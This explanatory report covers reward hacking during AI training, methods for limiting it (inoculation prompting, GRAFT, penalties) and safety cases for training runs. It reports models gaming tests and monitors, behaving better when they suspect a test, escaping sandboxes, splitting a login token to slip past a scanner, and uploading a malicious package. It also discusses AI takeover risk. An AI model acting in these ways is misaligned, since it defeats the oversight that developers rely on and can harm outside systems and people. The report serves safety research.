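Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that the training had done little harm, but pointed out a case these tests could miss. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered its score only in those, that would be about 15 episodes per million across the whole run. The general measure would hardly change, but a large run might still teach the model to stop mentioning such goals. Redwood's reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed this or other worrying evidence.

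Anthropic's error was larger, affecting about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. An earlier, separate fault exposed Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because staff were unsure whether to avoid this.

Redwood Research suggests reading 100 randomly chosen inputs to the reward function. This would almost always find a fault affecting 8% of episodes, missing it about once in 4,000 tries, but would find a fault affecting 0.01% of episodes only about once in 100 tries. A more scalable test is to alter the reasoning in a sample of episodes, keep everything else the same, and check whether the reward changes.

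Hiding the reasoning from the grader doesn't fully protect it. Training rewards a model for making its answers look good, and this habit can carry over to its reasoning. Developers also train new models on the outputs of older ones, which can pass on reasoning that already leaves things out. Redwood Research thinks either effect could matter more than a small amount of accidental grading.

### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

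*Inoculation prompting* is the technique that kept the hacking Llama models from becoming much more misaligned. During training, developers add an instruction that permits or requests the hack, and they remove the instruction afterwards. In one of its prompts, Anthropic told the model that the run was meant to test environments for weaknesses, so hacking would help the developers.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study of models that became misaligned after learning to hack, using a training prompt that allowed the hacking reduced that misalignment by 75–90%. Anthropic has since begun to use this technique in training its Claude models. The company suggests that the prompt interrupts the association between cheating and other bad behaviour. When the prompt allows a shortcut, a model can take it and still be a helpful assistant,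 so training is less likely to change the model's character.

The method needs no monitor, but the developers must know roughly what kind of hack to permit. It is also a weak defence against hacking itself. In the December 2025 benchmark, some inoculated models hardly hacked once the prompt was removed, while others hacked almost all the time. The prompt that protected best also harmed programming performance most.

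Another weakness is that the bad behaviour may still appear under certain conditions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on code with hidden security flaws, and every example included an instruction telling the model it was malicious and evil. The trained model seemed well behaved on standard questions when given no instruction, but it gave misaligned answers when told to be a truth-seeking AI or a direct, honest assistant. The same instructions did not have this effect on ordinary GPT-4.1.

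In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 claimed to be Hitler in 31% of replies when asked its name in the format of those answers. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, this largely suppressed the claim when the instruction was absent, but they made it nearly every time when the instruction was present. They also made it in a substantial share of replies when told the opposite, never to adopt an unexpected character.

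The model had apparently learned to link the behaviour to a loose set of cues. Developers can't list every cue in advance, but *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests they could look for prompts that produce internal activity similar to that under the original training prompt. Prompts with more similar activity brought back more of the suppressed behaviour.

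These experiments trained models on fixed examples, often written by another model, whereas Anthropic used reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Training on a model's own writing seems to help. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, then asked it other questions with the original prompt. It gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training examples, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Including written reasoning in the examples also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 6.3% after training on answers with the reasoning removed, and 3.1% after training on the same answers with the reasoning included. The study doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because none of its experiments used full reinforcement learning. But tests that leave out the inoculation prompt and similar prompts could miss a remaining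 problem.

The same study gives a reason not to rely on good data to offset bad data. Models trained on a mixture of 20% flawed code and 80% harmless conversation behaved well on ordinary questions. But when asked to format their answers as Python code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22% of the time and GPT-4.1 31% of the time. A few hackable environments among thousands of sound ones could cause a similar problem that appears only on tasks resembling the flawed ones.

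### Confining what the model learns from hacks

Ward and colleagues propose to let the model learn a hack in a part of the network that the developers later remove. Their method is called GRAFT, short for Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning. It freezes the starting model and adds two small sets of neurons to each layer, a "retain" adapter for wanted behaviour and a "forget" adapter for unwanted behaviour. Each training step works as follows:

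1. The model attempts the training tasks with both adapters switched on, and the grader scores the attempts as usual.
2. A monitor flags the episodes in which it detects a hack.
3. Unflagged episodes update both adapters. Flagged episodes update only the forget adapter, with double strength.
4. The model also practises on separate "anchor" tasks, ideally ones it can't hack, with only the retain adapter switched on. These episodes update only the retain adapter.

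If ∇ℓ is the update that an episode would normally cause, the updates to the two adapters are proportional to

$$g_{\text{retain}} = \sum_{\text{unflagged}} \nabla\ell + \sum_{\text{anchor}} \nabla\ell \qquad\qquad g_{\text{forget}} = \sum_{\text{unflagged}} \nabla\ell + 2\sum_{\text{flagged}} \nabla\ell$$

After training, the developers remove the forget adapter and deploy the rest.

The monitor never changes an episode's reward, so evading it doesn't increase the model's reward. Without the doubling, training would still favour evasion, because only one of the two adapters learns from a flagged hack and the model would therefore learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones.

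The advantage calculation also needs one change. In the group of eight programs, the average reward now excludes the flagged table, so it is 1/7. The honest program and the table each have an advantage of 1.98, but the table's advantage affects only the forget adapter. The other six programs each have an advantage of −0.33, so the seven advantages that reach the retain adapter add up to zero. The usual average would make that sum negative, which made the final model less stable.

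Unflagged hacks still update the retain adapter, so it isn't obvious why the method would suppress them. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons. Once a model earns full marks with a detectable hack, training does little to push it toward others. If the forget adapter already makes an undetected hack likely, rewarding that hack changes the retain adapter less. Most of the change may also happen in the forget adapter because it already contains features useful for hacking. They have good evidence for the first explanation in one experiment, but only weak evidence for the other two.

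In that experiment, Qwen3-8B played an arithmetic game. For instance, it had to reach 98 using 44, 19 and 35 once each. The model returned both its solution and the test used to check it, so it could replace the test with one that always passed, delete the rule about using each number once, or switch to an easier problem. The monitor detected only the always-passing tests.

When the developers penalised flagged episodes, the model stopped replacing the test but deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts. Since the monitor could not detect this, the developers would have believed the model never hacked. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts during training. After the researchers removed the forget adapter, its total hacking rate was 1.6%, compared with 4.7% for the starting model. In a version of the game without loopholes, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points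 higher than the starting model's. When the researchers instead updated both adapters on every episode and then removed one, the model still hacked in about 22% of attempts, so most of the benefit came from separating the updates.

Inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT when only half the problems could be hacked, but worse when all of them could.

The researchers also trained a tiny model with 135 million parameters in six simple environments. In one, it answered questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earned extra reward for using the words "actually", "exactly", "quite" and "indeed". The monitor could detect all of these except "indeed". Training with penalties taught the model to write "indeed" every time. Discarding also taught models to use mainly undetectable hacks. GRAFT led to less hacking than every other method tested, though it often did worse at the intended task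 than training with penalties. GRAFT often reduced hacking considerably even when the monitor caught only a tenth of the detectable cases.

To test a larger model, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at technical tasks. Half of the attempts contained hacks, and only a fifth of the hacks were labeled. When prompted to hack on 99 new tasks, the trained model never did, while a model trained only on honest attempts hacked about 30% of the time. Without that prompt, models trained with most of the methods hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so the results provide little evidence about which method is best. The researchers ran each method only once and did not use reinforcement learning in this experiment.

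GRAFT can fail in several ways. If the model learns to hack on every attempt, it produces no honest solutions to learn from. Useful skills may end up in the forget adapter and disappear with it. The hacks the monitor catches may be too different from those it misses. In an addition task, swapping which hacks the monitor could detect left the final model hacking about 60% of the time. Leaving out the anchor tasks reduced performance on the intended task to almost nothing in two of the six simple environments.

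The reinforcement learning experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, tasks with a single response, and monitors with simple, deliberate blind spots. The researchers also chose settings in which penalties were known to fail, so the comparison doesn't show how often GRAFT would be the better choice in practice. The model also keeps hacking during training, which is a problem for agents with real tools because removing an adapter afterwards would not undo an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

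A variant described in *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* uses artificial pairs of examples to prepare one adapter for hacking before training starts, so it needs no labelled hacks from the training run. It suppressed about 63% of the hacking, while methods with labelled examples suppressed nearly all of it. Developers with several monitors could also use some for penalties and others to decide which adapter to train.

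### The methods compared

| Method | What developers need to detect | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | The point where true performance peaks | Hacks learned before that point, and unfinished honest learning |
| Drift penalty | Nothing during training, but they must choose its strength | Hacks close to the starting model's behaviour, and slower honest learning |
| Gradient regularisation | Nothing during training | Hacks that work in many slightly different forms |
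| *MONA* | Nothing, but an overseer must judge each step | Single-step hacks, and probably fewer good long-term plans |
| Penalising flagged episodes | Most hacks, including every common kind | Hacks the monitor misses, and a reason to conceal them |
| Discarding flagged episodes | Nearly all hacks, with few false alarms | Hacks the monitor misses, with more influence on each update |
| Inoculation prompting | The general kind of hack, before training | Often the hack itself, and misalignment that certain prompts can bring back |
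| GRAFT | Some hacks that resemble the undetected ones | Hacking during training, unrelated hacks, and some loss of skill |

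## How does grader quality limit the safety case for a new training run?

Every method for limiting the damage from gaming leaves some gaming, so before a large training run, a developer needs good reason to believe that the remaining gaming will do no serious harm. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power set out such reasons in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a stated activity is acceptably safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the practice to AI developers, who should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training, and safe enough to deploy.

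### Four claims and their weak points

A case for a training run has to establish four things:

- *Tracking.* The reward follows the intended objective on the episodes the run will produce.
- *Rarity.* Any gaming that remains is too rare or too mild to shape the model.
- *Detection.* If tracking or rarity fails, the developer's checks will show it.
- *Reversal.* The developer can then stop the run and undo its effects.

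Tracking and rarity prevent the model from going wrong, while detection and reversal let the developer recover if it does. Serious harm requires both prevention and recovery to fail. If each fails 20% of the time, independently, 4% of runs end in serious harm. But suppose the monitor comes from the same model family as the AI judge that grades the training, so a trick that fools one usually fools the other. If recovery then fails in 80% of the cases where prevention has failed, 16% of runs end in serious harm.

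Developers test tracking by comparing the grader's scores with a reference score on a sample of attempts. The reference score comes from another grader, which may have the same faults. The policies that learned to write fake refusals fooled the reference judge as well as the judge they trained against. The two scores therefore rose together, which a developer would have taken as good evidence of tracking.

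A safety case that relies on hacks being rare needs someone to recognise and count them. It also needs a threshold below which they are harmless, which experiments so far haven't established. Anthropic's model trained on 80 hackable environments and the models trained on a mixture with 20% flawed code both picked up bad behaviour, but neither result shows how few hackable environments or how little flawed code would be harmless.

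Detecting misbehavior depends on evaluations, which also use graders. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test scenarios and the grader catches half of them, giving a measured rate of 1%. If the next model misbehaves in 3% of scenarios but the grader catches only a fifth, the measured rate falls to 0.6%, and the developer concludes that the new run went better.

An evaluation can also fail to test for the right thing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a post on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted to GitHub, where earlier models had given up. In another task, a scanner blocked the model after detecting a login token, so the model split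 the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this kind of behaviour, and the company noticed it only because it was monitoring a small group of employees using the model.

Reversing a training run also depends on graders. Developers can always reload an earlier checkpoint, but they need some way to measure which one is clean, and reloading it doesn't undo what the model has done elsewhere. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but other participants had already seen the technique, and six later records on the benchmark cite it. That leak did no harm. But in one of the misconfigured tests that Anthropic investigated, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

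The safety case also depends on a working off switch. On September 20, 2026, an internal OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups, and its kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). By November, OpenAI could stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Although that is fast for a human operator, 1,000 agents that each act every five seconds could take up to 7,000 more actions in that time.

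### What a clean audit shows

The most direct way to test rarity is to draw episodes at random and check each for hacks. If hacks make up a share p of all episodes, the chance that n random ones contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an audit of 10,000 episodes finds no hacks, the 95% upper bound on the hack rate is about 0.03%. A run of ten million episodes could still contain 3,000 hacks. If the auditor recognises only a share s of the hacks in the n episodes it checks, the bound becomes 3/(sn), so missing half the hacks doubles the bound.

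| Audit | Hacks found | Upper bound on hacking rate | Hacks in ten million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random episodes, perfect auditor | 0 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 random episodes, perfect auditor | 1 | 0.047% | 4,700 |
| 10,000 random episodes, auditor catches half | 0 | 0.06% | 6,000 |
| 300,000 random episodes, perfect auditor | 0 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 100 episodes from each of 100 random environments, perfect auditor | 0 | 3% | 300,000 |

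The last row is so much worse because episodes from the same environment share its flaws. If the model hacks a flawed environment every time, 100 episodes from it provide no more information than one, so auditing 10,000 episodes from 100 environments in effect examines only 100 cases. Drawing the 10,000 episodes at random from the whole run avoids this.

Developers also have to estimate the auditor's catch rate. Suppose they plant 20 known hacks and the auditor finds 10. The true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 30%, which raises the bound to 0.1%, or 10,000 hacks. The auditor may also do worse on hacks that nobody has thought of yet. Reading more episodes doesn't solve this problem, and people soon can't keep up. At five minutes each, 300,000 episodes take 25,000 hours. AI models therefore do most of the reading, and they may miss the same hacks that the grader misses.

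Anthropic's search for real break-ins shows that a large audit can miss a serious incident. The company first used AI agents to look for transcripts in which a model might have had internet access, scanned roughly 141,000 of them, and found three incidents. The agents had overlooked another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

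The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but an auditor that catches only 47% of incidents would find all four about one time in twenty. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are weak evidence of how well the search would find a different kind of incident.

*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* distinguishes four conclusions that people draw from 10,000 clean tests: that the tests showed no failure, that the model passed, that the system won't fail in use, and that it can't fail. Random sampling lets a developer go beyond the first conclusion and put a numerical bound on failures in other episodes from the same source, but a safety case for a new run needs a bound for episodes that don't exist yet.

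### From today's model to tomorrow's

Before a run, developers can only audit attempts by the starting model. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the hack in the earlier two-strategy example starts at 0.03% of attempts, the highest rate consistent with the clean audit, it grows to half of all attempts once the total optimisation pressure reaches about 12.5.

A larger audit before the run doesn't help much. To be 95% sure that the hack would still be below 1% of attempts at a pressure of 21.3, the end point of the earlier example, developers would need to audit about 300 million attempts, thirty times as many as the run contains, and find no instance of the hack. Even then, the audit would cover only hacks the starting model can already carry out. An audit of OpenAI's earlier models would have found no hour-long searches for holes in the sandbox, because those models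 stopped trying.

Audits during the run work better. In the same example, one unit of pressure multiplies the odds of a hack by about 1.9, so a hack at 0.03% grows to only about 0.06%. Developers who audit at every unit of pressure can bound how much hacking grows before the next audit, as long as no new hack appears with a much larger advantage. They can't bound the whole run in advance this way, so they have to renew the safety case as the run proceeds.

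Renewing a safety case is normal, because safety engineering continues from development until the system is retired, as Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Engineers first define which parts of the system they are responsible for, then state the conditions in which those parts must be safe. For a training run, those parts clearly include the graders and the sandbox. The conditions are harder to state, because a model that learns a new skill can reach parts of its surroundings that earlier versions could not. Long doubts that anyone yet knows how to apply these methods to highly capable AI.

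### A case built on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving work through what a developer would have to show about an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains it by debate. The argument for safety has four parts:

- The agent has become good at the debate game.
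- Being good at the game implies that the agent is mostly honest.
- The agent will not become much less honest in use, because training continues there.
- The setting in which the agent works can tolerate some errors.

The company can't conclude that the agent is good at the game just because its score has levelled off. The agent may have stopped improving because training never led it to try certain strategies, and a model that wanted to keep some behaviour could avoid exploring the alternatives. The sketch therefore needs a guarantee that training has explored enough, which existing reinforcement learning methods don't provide.

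The argument that a skilled debater will also be honest depends on human judgement. A debate breaks a hard question into smaller ones until it reaches questions that a person can settle. People will get some of these wrong. If their mistakes are rare and scattered, an honest debater should still win most of the time. But if people regularly and wrongly trust a certain kind of statistic, for example, debaters can learn to steer towards it, and training will then reward dishonest answers. Buhl and colleagues have to assume that such systematic errors are too rare for this to happen. The human judge is a grader, and as with a test suite, the pattern of its errors matters more than their number. The sketch also needs a solution to obfuscated arguments.

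Debate guarantees only that the agent will be honest most of the time, so it matters how many errors the company can tolerate. Suppose an agent hands in 1,000 pieces of work a week, 1% of them are bad, and the company can tolerate 20 bad pieces a week. If the errors fall at random, the agent exceeds this limit in fewer than one week in 500. But 1% of a year's work is 520 pieces, and a dishonest agent could put them all into one week while keeping its yearly error rate at 1%. The company therefore has to show either that no short burst of bad work could do great damage, or that continued training would correct the agent before it did.

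Buhl and colleagues present these gaps in their safety case sketch as open research problems. DeepMind's later experiment with debate fills in a small part of the sketch. A trained critic kept a weak judge useful throughout a run, but the task was competition mathematics, where the researchers could measure accuracy against known answers. The sketch also starts from an agent that training has already made mostly honest. During that training, the developer can't yet rely on the agent's honesty and needs another reason to think the run is safe.

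### When the model suspects a test

Many checks in a safety case test how a model behaves, and recent models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Suppose a model suspects this in 96% of the tests it faces.

A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it normally would. In the worst case, though, it behaves well whenever it suspects a test, so only the 4% of tests it doesn't suspect are informative. If 10,000 tests found no misconduct, only 400 would count, and the upper bound on the rate of misconduct by an unsuspecting model would rise from 0.03% to about 0.75%. Those 400 may also be unusual scenarios, so the bound might not apply to ordinary work.

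The worst case is plausible. Adding one line about a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating by about four-fifths in tests with planted opportunities to cheat. The late version of o3 kept its promises when it believed its grader rewarded honesty. When Anthropic questioned Claude Mythos 5 about the PyPI attack, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

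A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects the case for detection far more than the case that hacks are rare. An auditor can count a hack in a training environment whether or not the model suspected a test, because the developer wants to know about the training episode itself. A clean evaluation, however, is used as evidence about other situations, where the model may not suspect a test.

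Developers mostly learn about a model's suspicions from its written reasoning, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company can rely on this reasoning less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any down. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to be a growing bottleneck for AI progress.

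### The pauses of 2026

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* was stricter about release than about training. It barred OpenAI from deploying a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until the company had sufficiently reduced the risks, but it required safeguards during development only at the "Critical" level. Under this rule, a run with badly flawed graders could go ahead if the model stayed below the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, covers models that the company has released and some internal use.

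On August 7, 2026, the month after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI decided that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, the first time it had paused any part of development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It also put its largest planned frontier run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. Besides security, OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before it proceeded.

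| Work paused | Reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal use of its long-running model | Behaviour that evaluations had missed | Limited use resumed before July 20 |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Hugging Face incident and Astra's cyber abilities | Training resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned frontier run | Need for tested safeguards and evidence of alignment | On hold in August, status unclear in early December |
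| OpenAI's training of its most powerful models | Escape of September 20 | Frontier training was resuming by October 23 |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Unauthorised access to real systems | Most training had resumed by August 31, but some environments remained paused |

OpenAI's October announcement, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, describes frontier training as resuming with stronger defences. It is unclear whether the resumed training included the largest planned run.

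Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks to add a detector of sandbox escapes. At the end of August, some were still awaiting human review and others a better version of the detector. The pause was narrower than OpenAI's because the rest of training continued. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic softened the wording of an earlier commitment to pause development if its models reached certain capabilities. Anthropic also requires every repaired environment to pass a new certification, which is a more direct check on graders. But the certification covers one environment at a time, so it doesn't establish that the whole run is safe.

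### New rules for starting a run

In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats a full safety case as an aspiration, because new behaviour is hard to predict at each new level of capability.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes OpenAI guidelines that make the graders part of the safety case. Staff should review the training data, tune the graders, and use AI agents to find and repair environments that a model could hack. They should also track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. The guidelines also cover the sandbox, tamper-proof records of every episode, and monitors that catch most known kinds of misconduct. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

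The guidelines also address bias in the people who write the safety case. A colleague who didn't help write it looks for flaws and estimates the risk separately in a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If someone finds a new fault that might invalidate the case, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

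The dissenting report is valuable because the author of a safety case usually wants the run to go ahead. It can't supply missing measurements, though. If the training team and the dissenter rely on the same auditor, a weakness in the auditor will mislead both. OpenAI was still introducing the guidelines internally when it published them, and they don't specify how strong the evidence has to be.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided its safeguards into stages. The research stage emphasises containing models in sandboxes, while alignment tests and close monitoring of behaviour come with internal deployment. This order is sensible if developers don't yet trust the model, but it makes the safety of the training run depend heavily on the sandbox.

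Outside OpenAI, firm rules for training are still scarce. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now arise during development and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. The institute wants to develop best practice with the companies rather than impose requirements. OpenAI has proposed requiring all developers to show adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't settle where the threshold lies or how a developer would pass the check.

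### Are small runs and layered safeguards enough?

The case for continuing is that developers can train at a small scale, look for problems, and add safeguards before training a larger model, so they don't need a perfect grader or a perfect forecast. If one safeguard fails, another should catch the problem, and developers can turn each failure into a new test.

OpenAI's experience with its long-running model offers some support. The company built new evaluations from the failures it had seen and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in real use. It also replayed a small set of earlier tasks with a new monitor that reviews each whole attempt. The monitor caught considerably more misconduct than the old safeguards, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low-severity. In the several weeks after access resumed, the company saw no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

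However, the severity rating is also a grade. One missed case was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed its own pauses. It could fairly reply that these were targeted and that its newer models behave better, but it also acknowledged that its pre-release testing had not revealed the misalignment behind the July incidents.

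A more basic limitation of small runs is that they reveal a problem only if it already exists at that scale. In the 2022 traffic simulation, the problem did not exist at that scale. Small runs still help with faults that don't depend on the model's ability, such as a wrong answer in a test file, but they help least with exploits that only the larger model can find.

Pachocki is more pessimistic about what current safeguards can support. He believes that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry agrees on shared safety standards. He considers the strongest counterargument to be that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves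 against dangerous AI. OpenAI, his company, has a commercial interest in continuing, which makes his call for caution more credible, although common rules would also make slowing down less costly for it.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has long warned that training may reward models for scoring well instead of really helping, and that this could end with AI systems taking control from people. There is strong evidence for the first part, including the growth of reward-seeking in o3. For the second part to happen, models would also have to carry the habit into situations where it leads them to seize control, and get past every remaining safeguard. The likelihood of these further steps is a matter of judgement, and no audit or evaluation could settle it in advance.

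Some critics think safety cases are the wrong basis for deciding how fast to develop AI. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. It argues that reviewers would have to make unprincipled judgements under great pressure to approve, so companies might continue as before with the reviewers' approval. Westover, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compares waiting for a case to fail with driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. He would prefer immediate limits on the use of AI in AI research, though he accepts that careful risk assessment should inform the pace.

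Westover mainly criticises a system that blocks dangerous deployments. A safety case required before training, as in OpenAI's guidelines, would take effect earlier, which partly answers his comparison with the cliff but not his objection about evidence. A developer can bound the hacks that its auditors recognise in past episodes, but it has no comparable method for bounding what a more capable model will learn next. On current evidence, small runs and layered safeguards are a good way to learn from failures that do limited damage, but they don't justify confidence that a much larger run will fail in the same limited ways.

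### A narrower claim

A training run can be safer than the grader that supplies its reward. In the experiment with six-digit problems, reliable audits made up for a very weak grader. A developer can use a cheap, flawed grader if a better check covers the same episodes. The quality of the developer's best independent check, whether an audit, a proof checker or a panel of experts, limits how confident it can be that the model will behave as intended. For work that nobody can check well, such as judging whether a research idea is promising, the developer has no better check than the grader.

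If the training machines have no internet connection and the sandbox holds, a model that games every grader still can't attack an outside company during the run. The developer can defend this containment claim without knowing whether the reward tracks the intended objective. The evidence is also easier to judge, because a successful escape is usually obvious.

A search that finds no escapes is weaker evidence than one that finds some, as with any clean audit. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack its new training environment, they found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks meant to be isolated. OpenAI can repair the holes they found, but the next model may be better at finding others. A monitor that watches network traffic adds protection because it doesn't depend on the model's explanations. If a monitor reads the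 model's reasoning, those explanations can keep it from raising an alarm, as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos 5.

These safeguards can justify a contained run even when the graders are weak, but they show only that the run is unlikely to harm anyone outside the sandbox while it lasts. Afterward, the developer has a model whose habits it doesn't fully know, and it will want to use that model to write code, conduct research or help train a successor. Each of these uses gives the model more access than it had during the run, and the developer again needs evidence about what the model learned to justify that access.
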